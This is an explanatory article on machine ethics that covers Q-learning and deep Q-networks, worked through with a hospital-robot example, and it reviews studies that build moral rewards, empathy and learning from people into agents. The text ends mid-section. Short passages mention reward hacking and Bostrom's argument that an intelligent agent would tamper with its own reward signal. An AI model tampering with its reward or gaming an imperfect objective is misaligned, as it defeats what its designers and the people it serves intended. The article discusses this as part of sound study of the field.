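# Q-learning and neural-network agents for ethical decision-making

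## Machine ethics, Q-learning and neural networks: the background

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act in ethically acceptable ways. Since about 2015, a growing share of this research has used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent (the program that makes the choices) by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. If a programmer awards a delivery robot points for every parcel that reaches its door, the robot will, after enough attempts, find a fast way to the door. Researchers in machine ethics also want the robot to behave decently on the way, without knocking people over or taking what belongs to someone else. Points for delivery alone do not train the robot to do this, and researchers disagree about what to add and where to add it.

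Some ethical decision-making agents store what they learn in a table, using an algorithm called Q-learning. Others use neural networks, from small ones that play simple games to language models.

### What machine ethics tries to build

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who helped to found machine ethics, described its subject in 2007 as "the behaviour of machines towards human users and other machines". Most writing on the ethics of technology instead concerns what people do with machines.

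In 2006, the philosopher James Moor proposed a scale of how much ethics a machine could have. The lowest level is a machine that merely has moral consequences, such as Moor's example of the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved children in Qatar's camel races. The second is an implicit ethical agent, which does no wrong because its programmers left it no opportunity. A cash machine, for instance, pays out the right sum without containing any representation of honesty. The third is an explicit ethical agent, which represents ethical principles and reasons with them, much as a chess program represents the board and works out the legal moves. The highest is a full ethical agent, which makes and justifies ethical judgments as people do and has consciousness and free will. According to *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, researchers now mainly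 want to build explicit agents.

Reinforcement learning agents are hard to place on this scale. An agent that avoids theft because it once lost points for stealing may have no principle about theft, although its designer had one in mind. Many researchers avoid this difficulty by using Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's looser notion of "functional morality". A machine has functional morality if it is moderately autonomous, can identify the morally relevant features of a situation and makes acceptable choices about them. Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025) point out in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* that this lets a builder proceed without first settling whether a machine can be a full moral agent.

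The same two writers distinguish machine ethics from AI alignment, a neighbouring field that aims to make AI behave as people intend. Alignment researchers tend to take their values from political philosophy and social science, and look for principles that people with different beliefs could all accept, while machine ethics draws mainly on moral theory. The two fields overlap in practice, and some researchers say their projects belong to both.

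Three families of moral theory recur in the experiments. Consequentialists judge an action by its results; under utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, the best action produces the greatest total well-being. Deontologists judge an action by whether it respects duties and rules, whatever the results. Virtue ethicists start from character and consider what a just, brave or temperate person would do. There are also particularists, who hold that universal principles are at best rules of thumb and that each case needs its own judgement. Some of the first neural networks in machine ethics came out of an argument about particularism.

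### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

In 2005 Allen, Wallach and Iva Smit divided the ways of building a moral machine into three, and surveys still use their division.

In the top-down approach, the builder encodes a theory or a set of rules before the machine is given any task. An early program called Jeremy is a simple example. For each possible action, the user entered who would be affected, roughly how much pleasure or displeasure each person would feel, and how likely this was. Jeremy then calculated which action would produce the greatest net pleasure. Anyone can follow how such a program reached its answer, and if the rules are written in logic, a computer can check the reasoning. However, rules cannot cover every situation, and someone has to encode all the relevant facts by hand.

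In the bottom-up approach, the builder supplies examples or experience and the machine learns from them. Allen compared this to the way a small child learns right and wrong from the people around it, without a theory. The main attraction is that a learning machine can respond to situations nobody foresaw. But the builder has little control over what it learns, and the result is often hard to inspect. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) adds more specific dangers: reward hacking, where an agent scores well on an imperfect reward without doing what its designer wanted, and data poisoning, where an adversary corrupts the training data. Learning also requires a large sample and a well-specified signal, both of which are hard to get in ethics.

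Hybrid systems combine ethical theory with learning from examples. MedEthEx, a 2006 adviser for health workers, took its list of duties from a standard textbook of biomedical ethics. An ethicist then gave it a set of dilemmas, the right answer to each, and an estimate of how strongly every available action satisfied or violated each duty. The program used these to work out how to weigh the duties against one another, then applied the result to new cases.

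The borders between the three categories are loose, and Zhong and colleagues call their own sorting a matter of interpretation. They classify reinforcement learning as bottom-up, which is only partly right for many of the agents in this field. When a utilitarian designer writes the reward function, the ethical theory is supplied top-down and only the behaviour is learned. *Learning Machine Morality* replaces the three categories with a continuum from fully rule-based to fully learned, and places most mainstream work at the two ends. For a reinforcement learning agent, it is more informative to ask who supplied the reward, the examples or the limits, and on what grounds.

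### Networks that judged cases

Researchers in machine ethics first used neural networks to judge actions, and only later to control agents. A neural network is a program built from many simple weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained one to classify short descriptions of cases in which somebody kills a person or lets a person die as acceptable or unacceptable, without giving it any moral principles. He then added a second network that compared similar cases with opposite verdicts to flag the feature that made the difference.

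The design bears on a philosophical dispute. The particularist Jonathan Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could classify situations without relying on principles. In the later *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini used more such networks to question this suggestion. A principle may still describe how a system sorts cases, even if nobody wrote one down for it.

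Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee put a neural network to a more practical use in 2009. They added a network that sorted actions into ethical levels to a belief-desire-intention agent, which stores its information about the world, its goals and its chosen actions separately. The survey by Zhong and colleagues lists the result under both logic-based methods and hybrids, so these categories overlap.

Guarini's neural networks were still among the few working examples of a learning approach to machine ethics in 2017, when Howard and Muntean published a similar project. They evolved a population of networks to find the one that best learnt human moral decisions in a lifeboat dilemma.

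In all these systems, the network classified cases, taking a finished description of each and returning a verdict. An agent acting in the world has a harder problem. It must choose one action after another, often before the consequences are visible, while also completing a task. A verdict that an action is bad is not enough to determine what the agent should do instead, or how much delay it should accept to avoid that action. Reinforcement learning deals with this kind of problem.

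### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts:

- a set of states, each a description of how things stand, such as where a robot is and what it is carrying;
- a set of actions;
- for each state *s* and action *a*, the probability of landing in each possible next state *s′*;
- a reward, the number that the agent receives at each step.

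"Markov" means that what happens next in this model depends only on the present state and action. This matters in ethics because a promise the agent made ten steps ago can affect its choice only if the description of the present state includes that promise. The same is true of a patient's consent or an object's ownership.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. To compare policies one needs a measure of how well an agent does over a whole episode, and that measure is the return, the total of the rewards:

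G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally, however late they come. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9.

The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(*s*, *a*), is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on. An agent that knew all the Q-values would not need to plan, because it could choose the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

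### Q-learning

No agent starts out with the Q-values. Q-learning estimates them from experience, and it does so without knowing the probabilities in the MDP. In its basic form, the tabular one, the agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, often all zero at first. After each step it corrects a single entry:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

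The arrow means "replace the old value with". Here *s* is the state the agent was in, *a* is the action it took, *r* is the reward it received and *s′* is the state it ended up in. max Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest entry in the table for the new state, across all available actions *a′*. The target, *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*), is the reward just received plus the best the agent currently expects from its new position. The bracket is the error, the gap between the target and the old estimate. The learning rate, α (alpha), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that gap the agent closes in each update.

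The agent must also explore. If it always took the action with the highest entry, it might settle early on a mediocre action and never discover a better one, so most versions have it act at random some of the time. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. "Optimal" means only that no other policy has a higher expected return, so whether the policy is good in any other sense depends on what the rewards measure.

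### A hospital robot

Suppose a robot carries medicine through a hospital at night. It receives a reward of +10 for delivering the medicine and −1 for every step, to discourage delay. It can take two routes from the pharmacy. The short route takes 2 steps and passes through a ward, where the robot wakes a patient. The long route takes 5 steps, goes round the ward and disturbs nobody.

With no discount the returns are easy to work out:

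- short route: 10 − 2 = 8
- long route: 10 − 5 = 5

On its first trip along the short route, the robot learns little about the first step because the delivery comes only at the end. The second step earns −1 + 10 = 9, so its entry in the table starts to rise towards 9. On later trips, the entry for the first step also rises because its target includes the value of the second step, which now reflects the reward for delivery.

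Suppose that the robot has already learnt that the second step is worth 9. The target for the first step is then −1 + 9 = 8. With a learning rate of 0.5 the robot closes half of the remaining gap on each trip:

| Trip | Old estimate | Target | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 7 |

The estimate rises from 0 to 4, 6 and 7, approaching 8. The entry for the long route approaches 5 in the same way. Once the short route has the higher entry, the robot takes it whenever it is not exploring, and it wakes the patient every night.

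Discounting makes the problem worse by widening the gap between the routes from 3 points to more than 4. At γ = 0.9, the short route is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, while the long one falls to about 2.5 because its delivery comes three steps later.

The robot has found the best policy for the rewards it was working with, and further training would only make its estimates more exact. But those rewards don't take the patient's sleep into account. Getting the robot to take the long way round for the patient's sake requires changing the rewards, changing how the robot learns from them, or limiting what it may do.

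### From the table to the neural network

A table is fine for two corridors. But suppose the hospital has 100 squares of floor and 20 patients, each asleep or awake. There are then 100 × 2²⁰ states, about 105 million, and with four directions to move in, the table needs about 420 million entries. Each additional patient doubles that number. Storing the table is a smaller problem than learning its values. The robot has to visit an entry, usually many times, before its value is useful, and it can't apply what it learns in one state to any other. If it learned what happens when it rolls past bed 7 while the patient in bed 12 is awake, it would have to learn this again for when that patient is asleep.

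A deep Q-network, or DQN, puts a neural network in the table's place. The network takes a description of the state as its input and gives as its output one estimated Q-value for each action. Training works towards the same target as before. Where tabular Q-learning overwrites one entry, however, a DQN adjusts the network's weights, conventionally written θ, so as to reduce the squared error:

[ *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*; θ⁻) − Q(*s*, *a*; θ) ]²

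The θ⁻ in the target stands for an older copy of the network's weights that is updated only occasionally. Without this copy, every change to the weights would also change the target the network is being trained to match. A DQN also stores past steps in a memory and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive steps are too similar to make good training data. Researchers at DeepMind made the method famous in 2015 with agents that learnt to play Atari video games from the screen image, in many cases at about the level of a human player.

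A DQN uses the same weights for all states, so training on one state also changes its estimates for states it represents similarly. This lets it estimate values for states it has never visited, but it also introduces a new source of error, because two states with similar representations may differ in the one respect that matters morally. A DQN also lacks tabular Q-learning's guarantee of reaching an optimal policy.

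Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the other neural method that recurs in these studies, trains the policy directly. Its network gives a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy. It learns from experience gathered with the current policy, whereas a DQN can reuse old experience.

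### What researchers have built

The fullest count of this work is a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*. They searched seven databases for "reinforcement learning" together with at least one of eight other phrases, including "machine ethics", "artificial moral agents" and "value alignment". The first version covered journal articles, conference papers and book chapters from before 4 January 2024. The search returned 605 results, but it is unclear how many were kept, because the first version gives both 62 and 48. A revision from September 2025 reports 808 papers found and 71 kept.

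The search did not cover preprints. It also missed any study that teaches an agent to avoid harm but uses none of the eight phrases, and this may well include much research on safe reinforcement learning. The reviewers did not expect to be exhaustive, and the detailed tables in their first version are best read as showing rough proportions.

The first version lists 22 papers that alter the learner's reward function, 8 that alter its policy, and 3 that alter its value function (the agent's estimates of future return). Two change the network's training objective, and four change something else, such as the set of available actions. A few papers appear in more than one category. The preference for reward is understandable, because a designer can add a penalty without changing the learning algorithm.

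Vishwanath and colleagues also sorted the papers by type of reinforcement learning. Thirteen used multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives a separate reward for each objective at every step, so ethics can have its own. Seven used inverse reinforcement learning or a variant, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour. Only three are listed under constrained or safe reinforcement learning, where the agent must stay within set limits. The reviewers write that most researchers chose the multi-objective or inverse kind, but the largest single category in their table, with 14 papers, is the ordinary reinforcement learning described above.

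Most of the papers did not state which moral theory they were implementing, so the reviewers had to infer it. They counted 13 papers that rely on the values of human experts, 12 that are deontological, 11 consequentialist and 4 based on virtue, with 5 left over. They classified work as deontological if the researchers had coded social norms, even though the agent was still maximising a number, and as consequentialist if there was no sign of rules or norms. Some of the 11 may therefore be consequentialist only by default, because reinforcement learning maximises something and the researchers mentioned no other theory. The number for virtue is low because character is hard to put into code.

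The work is recent, and the number of papers rose steadily from 2020 to a peak in 2023, the last full year covered by the first version's search. Teams rarely share test environments, and most do not specify whose ethics the agent should follow. The counts show where researchers have put their effort but are weak evidence of which methods work.

### Six positions

This work has produced six positions, which lead to different designs for the hospital robot. Some builders write a moral theory into the reward, so that the robot is penalised for waking a patient according to the harm this does. Others have the robot learn from people, for instance by comparing its routes with those nurses take. A third group makes the patients' rest a separate objective that comes before delivery, and uses speed only to choose between routes that serve the patients equally well. Those who prefer stated norms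 explicitly prohibit the robot from waking patients, and block or penalise violations. Supporters of virtue ethics try to train a lasting disposition, such as consideration for others, that should guide the robot both in the ward and in places no rule mentions. The last group doubts that anyone knows which moral theory is correct, and has the robot act on a compromise between several, weighted by their credibility.

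## Writing a moral theory into the reward

The simplest way to stop the hospital robot waking patients is to penalise it for doing so. With the rewards given earlier, the short route through the ward is worth 8 and the long one 5, so the robot will take the long route if the penalty for waking a patient is above 3. A better argument for this approach than convenience is that an agent maximising expected return already has the form of a consequentialist, so the reward looks like the natural place for a moral theory.

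### Return as utility

Nobody can foresee all the consequences of an action, so many utilitarians judge it by the total well-being they expect it to produce. A Q-value is also an expected total, of the rewards that follow an action. If the reward at each step measures the well-being of everyone affected, the action with the highest Q-value is the right one by this utilitarian standard. Jeremy's users had to enter the likely effects of every action by hand, but a Q-learning agent learns them by trial and error. Its builder still has to specify what is good and how good it is.

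Utilitarians also distinguish a standard for judging actions from a procedure for choosing them. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, did not expect anyone to add up pleasures and pains before every decision. A trained Q-learning agent doesn't do this either, because it did the adding up during training.

Maximising expected reward matches utilitarianism only imperfectly. With a discount factor below 1, well-being counts for less merely because it comes later, which many utilitarians reject. A reward function can also express non-utilitarian rules, since a designer can penalise lying regardless of its results. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that reinforcement learning commits its users to a form of utilitarianism, and that systems meant to benefit humanity may fail to do so if their builders leave the ethical assumptions unstated.

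*Q-learning as a model of utilitarianism in a human-machine team* (Krening, 2023) applies the comparison to people and machines working together. Vishwanath and colleagues class it as an empirical, consequentialist study that uses ordinary reinforcement learning. It is one of only three studies in their review where they found that the human-machine team decides the ethics, so a utilitarian reward need not come from the designer alone. Q-learning has an advantage for such a team because it estimates a value for every available action, which lets a person see how the agent ranks the alternatives and by what margin. But the ranking explains little, because a person can't tell from a value of 7 whose well-being went into it.

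### An agent that has to find out what is right

A designer who is unsure which actions are right cannot simply write down the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) had the agent discover the right reward. They used a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the state directly but receives observations whose probabilities depend on the hidden state and the action it took. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it with each observation.

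In their version, the hidden state includes the "true" ethical utility function, so the agent is uncertain about what is right in the same way that it is uncertain about what is behind a door. It tries to maximise the true function, whichever that turns out to be, and an action can be worth taking just for what the agent learns from it.

The paper's first example is Stuart Armstrong's Cake or Death problem. The agent assigns equal probability to baking people cakes being ethical and to killing people being ethical. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion which is ethical. The reward is 1 for baking if baking is ethical, 3 for killing if killing is ethical, and 0 for a wrong choice. Asking doesn't reduce the reward.

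| Policy | If baking is right | If killing is right | Value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The best policy is to ask, but its expected reward is only 0.5 higher than that of killing at once. If asking reduced the reward by more than 0.5, the agent would do best to kill three people without checking. An agent that couldn't ask would kill whenever it thought there was more than one chance in four that killing was right. At even odds, a penalty above 2 for wrongful killing would make baking better than killing.

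Abel and colleagues say that their agent would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong, because it avoids exploratory actions that could result in very low utility. That is true only if the utility functions it considers assign a large penalty to the experiments, and those in Cake or Death assign no penalty to wrongful killing.

The POMDP does solve a problem that Armstrong had found in an earlier design, whose agent maximised a mixture of the possible utility functions, weighted by the probability it currently gave each one. Such an agent may expect a higher score if it doesn't ask which function is correct. Under its current weights, killing is worth 1.5 and baking 0.5. If it asks, it has an even chance of ending up baking, so under the same weights asking is worth only 1, and the agent kills without asking. In the POMDP, the agent's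 belief about the objective can change but the objective itself stays fixed, so the agent cannot make its task easier by staying ignorant.

### The burning room

In the second dilemma, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. If there is a fire, the short route goes through it, and the robot has a 70% chance of burning if it goes that way. The long route avoids the fire but leaves a 5% chance that the object burns in the meantime.

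The robot receives a reward of 10 for bringing the object back by the short route and 6 by the long one, −10 for losing the object, and −0.5 for asking whether the person values the object or the robot more. The reward for losing the robot is −20 if the person values the robot more and −5 if they value the object more. Abel and colleagues conclude that in a fire the robot should ask first, then take the short route if the person values the object more and the long one if they value the robot more.

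Their figures support this only after a correction. They value the long route at 5.7 in a fire and the short route at 6.5 when the object matters more, but the 5.7 leaves out the 5% chance of losing 10 points. Including it lowers the value of the long route to 5.2. At even odds and without discounting, asking is then worth (5.2 + 6.5) / 2 − 0.5 = 5.35, so the robot should ask. With the uncorrected 5.7, asking would be worth 5.6, slightly less than taking the long route without asking.

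The values for the short route contain another inconsistency. The 6.5 is based on the object surviving even if the robot burns, but the −11 for the case where the robot matters more is based on the object burning too. If the object burns with the robot, the short route is worth −0.5 at best, and the long route is better whatever the person values, so there is no point in asking. The recommended behaviour depends on fractions of a point and on details that are easy to get wrong, although none of this is an error in the POMDP framework.

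Abel and colleagues concede that the framework has a serious practical problem. No algorithm can find the optimal policy for every POMDP with an unlimited horizon. With a fixed number of steps, an optimal policy can be computed, but doing so is intractable in general. They hope future work will produce approximate methods with guaranteed limits on the error, so that an agent always stays close to the best ethical behaviour.

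They also treat asking as a stand-in for the harder problem of learning what people value, and leave open who should teach the agent when teachers disagree. The designer still has to supply the list of possible utility functions, and if the right one is missing, the agent can't find it by asking. A separate dispute concerns whether an agent that follows such a function is moral, or moral only by accident.

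The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different objection in 2014. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would tamper with its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. Abel and colleagues reply that this applies only to an agent whose goal is to receive rewards. An agent that knows its reward function judges its plans by that function, so it gains nothing from a false signal. This is a fair reply for their own agent, but it doesn't cover an ordinary Q-learning agent, which learns only from the rewards it receives.

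### Five moral rewards in three games

Abel and colleagues say little about what an ethical utility function should contain. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) wrote five such functions, based on three kinds of moral theory, and had the agents play against one another and against a selfish agent. They have since used moral rewards to train language models.

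In each game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each pair of payoffs below lists the agent's first and its opponent's second.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

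In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, defecting pays more only if the other player cooperates, and in the Stag Hunt, only if the other player defects.

The selfish agent learns from these payoffs directly, while a moral agent learns from a different reward calculated from the payoffs or the moves. In the formulas below, M is the agent's own payoff in the round and O is its opponent's.

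| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | M + O |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue: equality | 1 − (difference between M and O) / (M + O) |
| Virtue: kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue: mixed | 0.5 × the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating |

All the agents used tabular Q-learning. The state was the pair of moves in the previous round, so each table had eight entries. Each pair of agents played 100 runs of 10,000 rounds.

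The selfish agent always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents never defected in any of the games, so they always cooperated with one another. The selfish agent exploited them, defecting while they cooperated, in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in 56–57% of runs of the Volunteer's Dilemma and in at most 43% of runs of the Stag Hunt.

Much of this follows from the formulas. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the utilitarian agent's reward is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if only one does and 4 if both defect. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the opponent does, and the same holds in the other two games, so the agent no longer faces a dilemma. It also has no reason to protect itself from exploitation, because its reward counts the opponent's points as much as its own.

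The deontological result is odder, because the agent kept cooperating with a selfish opponent that always defected, and nothing in its reward explains why. The norm forbids defecting against someone who has just cooperated but does not apply to someone who has just defected, so against this opponent the agent gets a reward of 0 whatever it does. It probably kept cooperating because of how the program chooses between two actions with equal Q-values. If so, its complete exploitation by the selfish agent is not evidence about deontology or even about this norm.

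The equality agent did worst of the moral agents, even at producing equality. Its formula gives mutual defection a score of 1, the same as mutual cooperation, because two players who both do badly are still equal. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half the runs. The formula protected the agent from selfish opponents, because defecting against a defector keeps the payoffs equal. But the agent exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attributed this to unfinished learning and found that the agent slowly came to cooperate with longer training.

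The agent whose reward gave equality and kindness the same weight behaved almost exactly like the kind agent, because the bonus for cooperating outweighed the loss of equality. Against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it earned a reward of 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting.

Tennant and colleagues describe their agents as very simplified versions of the theories and see their main contribution as a method. The experiments are most useful for checking the reward formulas. A reward can look like a fair summary of a moral idea and still permit something that nobody who holds the idea would accept, as eight table entries were enough to show for equality.

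### The golden rule in a neural network

Calculating the rewards in those games requires knowing what the other player receives. A robot sharing a room with a cat doesn't have that information. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had their agent guess what the other receives by imagining itself in the other's place, an idea loosely based on the golden rule.

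Their agent is a DQN with a second network. The first network learns ordinary Q-values from the agent's own rewards. After each step, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and the other creature have swapped positions, and uses the first network to estimate how good that state would be for the agent. The second network, which chooses the actions, then learns towards a weighted average:

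target = β × (the agent's own target) + (1 − β) × γ × (the best Q-value in the swapped state)

The weight β sets how selfish the agent is. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at β = 0 it acts only on its estimate of the other's interests. The reward itself stays the same, and the agent extends it to somebody else.

In the first test, a robot shared a gridworld with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it stayed in operation. When the two collided, their positions determined which one was harmed. Harm to the robot ended the episode, while a harmed cat left the room. The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which made their task easier because the cat was the only danger. The less selfish ones learnt more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. They had not been told that harming a cat was bad, but had learnt that such collisions were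 bad for a robot.

The second test had nine batteries for a robot and a simulated human to collect. The first was worth 1 point to whoever picked it up, the second 0.9, and so on. A fully selfish robot hoarded them, and a robot with β = 0.25 ended up with fewer than the human. The division was most equal at β = 0.5.

For comparison, Bussmann and colleagues trained ordinary DQNs with hand-written rewards, and a 100-point penalty for harming the cat also reduced the harm. The advantage of empathy is that it might cover harms the designer never listed, but neither test included such a harm. The empathy method also relied on a good deal of help, since the program had access to the cat's location even when the robot couldn't see it, and the researchers coded the swap by hand.

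The deeper difficulty is that others may not want what the agent wants. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may gain from plugging itself into a wall socket, which would not benefit a cat. Somebody has to decide which rewards carry over to which creatures, and they left this for future work. A later method, in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), does change the reward itself, by adding an incentive for empathy and a separate penalty for side effects to the task reward of a DQN.

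### Whose numbers?

An obvious objection to all these agents is that the rewards encode the designer's moral opinions, and the agent only learns to act on them. The hospital robot shows how arbitrary these rewards can be, because their effect depends on the discount factor γ, which looks like a purely technical setting. Without discounting, a penalty of 4 is enough to stop the robot from waking a patient. At γ = 0.9, the gap between the routes is about 4.6, so the same penalty fails and the robot wakes the patient every night.

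Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, make this objection to Abel and colleagues, among others. They ask why a drone should lose 10 points rather than 50 for delaying a medical delivery by a minute. They tested how much such choices matter in three kinds of gridworld, in which a drone delivered disaster aid, crossed a game reserve, or carried a defibrillator to a patient in cardiac arrest. For each kind, a single programmer wrote and tuned five reward functions by hand, and the researchers tried each in five grids. In many grids the results varied widely with the programmer's numbers, even though the moral aim was the same.

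They instead take the reward from a mathematical model that specialists already use. For the defibrillator, they use an estimate of the patient's chance of survival after *t* minutes, 0.549 × *t*^(−0.584). This gives about 55% at one minute, 37% at two and 21% at five, so early delays reduce the chance of survival far more than later ones, which a flat penalty per step doesn't capture.

The drones trained on models did better on average than those with hand-written rewards. The difference was clearest in the game reserve, where they disturbed no wildlife in any grid. But they only equalled the best hand-written reward in the defibrillator task, and did worse than it in some of the disaster grids. The comparison also favours the models, because in the disaster and medical cases Rigley and colleagues scored all the drones with the formulas used to reward the model-trained ones. The variation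 among the hand-written rewards is better evidence than the models' higher average performance.

A designer who borrows a model still has to use their own judgement. For the disaster drone, Rigley and colleagues multiplied predicted deaths, people affected and financial damage, assuming that all three matter equally. That assumption is a moral decision that no damage model can justify. The researchers accept that the moral principles come from people, and claim only that using a model is a more reliable way to turn those principles into numbers than a programmer's intuition.

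So the objection is right that choosing the numbers is an ethical decision. It is a weaker argument for keeping numbers out of the reward, since any agent that trades speed against sleep gives sleep some weight, and people can at least challenge a weight that is written down. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, argue that choosing a utility function implicitly builds in ethical and social values, and that designers need to make these explicit. They propose a logic for stating a trained agent's obligations, so that people can discuss those obligations instead of numbers.

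Health services already assign explicit numerical values to outcomes. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* cites the quality-adjusted life year, which several countries use to decide which treatments to fund. A year of healthy life counts as 1 and death as 0, and an outcome worse than death can be negative. Health economists usually derive the values between 0 and 1 from surveys of the public rather than from one programmer's judgement.

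## Learning right and wrong from people

Surveying the public gives more people a say in the moral weights, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes to ask about. A hospital robot will meet situations that no survey or reward function covers. Researchers who want agents to learn ethics from people argue that nobody can write morality down in full, but most people behave decently without a written list and can usually tell which of two actions is worse. An agent could therefore learn from people's actions and judgments.

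Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a supermarket robot. Its designer can easily reward it for finding the items and paying, but would also have to think of helping lost children, assisting elderly shoppers and reporting wet floors, and choose a sensible reward for each. They propose that the designer write only the shopping reward and have the robot learn the rest from records of human behaviour.

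### Ethics shaping

These records don't have to come from people doing the robot's task. Wu and Lin assume that most people act ethically in normal circumstances, whatever their goals, so data on people jogging or wandering about will do. This data is easier to collect than data on skilled shoppers. Combining data from people with different goals should also filter out habits specific to one goal and leave the conduct that people share.

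The program first turns the records into a human policy, which gives the probability that people would take each action in each state. It then measures how far the agent's policy is from this one, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = sum over actions of P_agent × ln(P_agent / P_human)

D is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The program adds a reward or penalty to the task reward according to these rules:

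| Situation | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| The agent favours the action more than people do, and people almost never take it | −cₙ × D |
| The agent favours the action less than people do, and people take it very often | +cₚ × D |
| Anything else | 0 |

The designer sets the two scale factors, cₙ and cₚ, and the thresholds for "almost never" and "very often".

Suppose that nurses walk through the sleeping ward on 2% of their night trips and go round it on the rest, while the hospital robot goes through on 90% of its trips. D is then about 3.2. With both scale factors at 1, the robot loses 3.2 points for going through the ward and gains 3.2 for going round, and this 6.4-point difference outweighs the short route's 3-point advantage. But the correction shrinks as the robot's behaviour approaches the nurses'. When the robot goes through on half its trips, D is about 1.3 and the two corrections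 total about 2.5, so the short route is again slightly better. The robot would therefore go on waking patients about half the time. Larger scale factors would reduce this, but the designer would still have to find the right values for them.

Wu and Lin tested the method on three tasks, using SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next. In the first task, a robot fetches milk from across a 10-by-10 room containing 16 babies, five of them crying. The task reward covers only the milk and the number of steps, but the robot should also comfort the crying babies and avoid running over the others. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so it can often do this with few extra steps. With shaping, the robot ran over fewer babies and comforted more than without it, and learnt the task about as fast. It also comforted more babies than the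 simulated people whose behaviour it had learnt from, because reinforcement learning let it plan a whole route, while they reacted only to babies next to them.

In the other two tasks, the agent drives a fast car on a busy road. In the first, injured cats lie in some of the lanes, and the shaped agent hit far fewer of them without a significant increase in collisions with other cars. In the second, the agent can rescue elderly people with dementia by driving to them. With shaping, it rescued many more of them, earned a slightly lower task reward, and had about as many collisions.

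None of these experiments used real human behaviour. Wu and Lin generated the "human" data from random walks that followed ethical rules they had set. In the first task, the simulated people obeyed the rules with 95% probability. In the cat task, they put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding cars, which many real drivers would not do. The results therefore show that shaping can pass on a pattern in the data, but the experiments don't test the assumption the method depends on, that most people act ethically.

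### Policy orchestration

Ethics shaping changes the reward while the agent learns its task. In *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019) instead train two complete policies and use a third component to switch between them.

The first policy comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The designer lists the features that might matter, and the algorithm finds weights for them that would make the demonstrated behaviour the best choice. The agent then learns a policy from this reward as usual. The second policy comes from ordinary Q-learning on the task's own reward.

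The third component, the orchestrator, chooses which policy to follow at each step. It is a contextual bandit, a simple algorithm that learns which of a few options pays best in which circumstances. Its pay-off at each step is

λ × (value under the learnt reward) + (1 − λ) × (value under the task reward)

where each value includes the immediate reward and the return expected from the next state. At λ = 0 the orchestrator follows only the task policy, and at λ = 1 only the one learnt from demonstrations.

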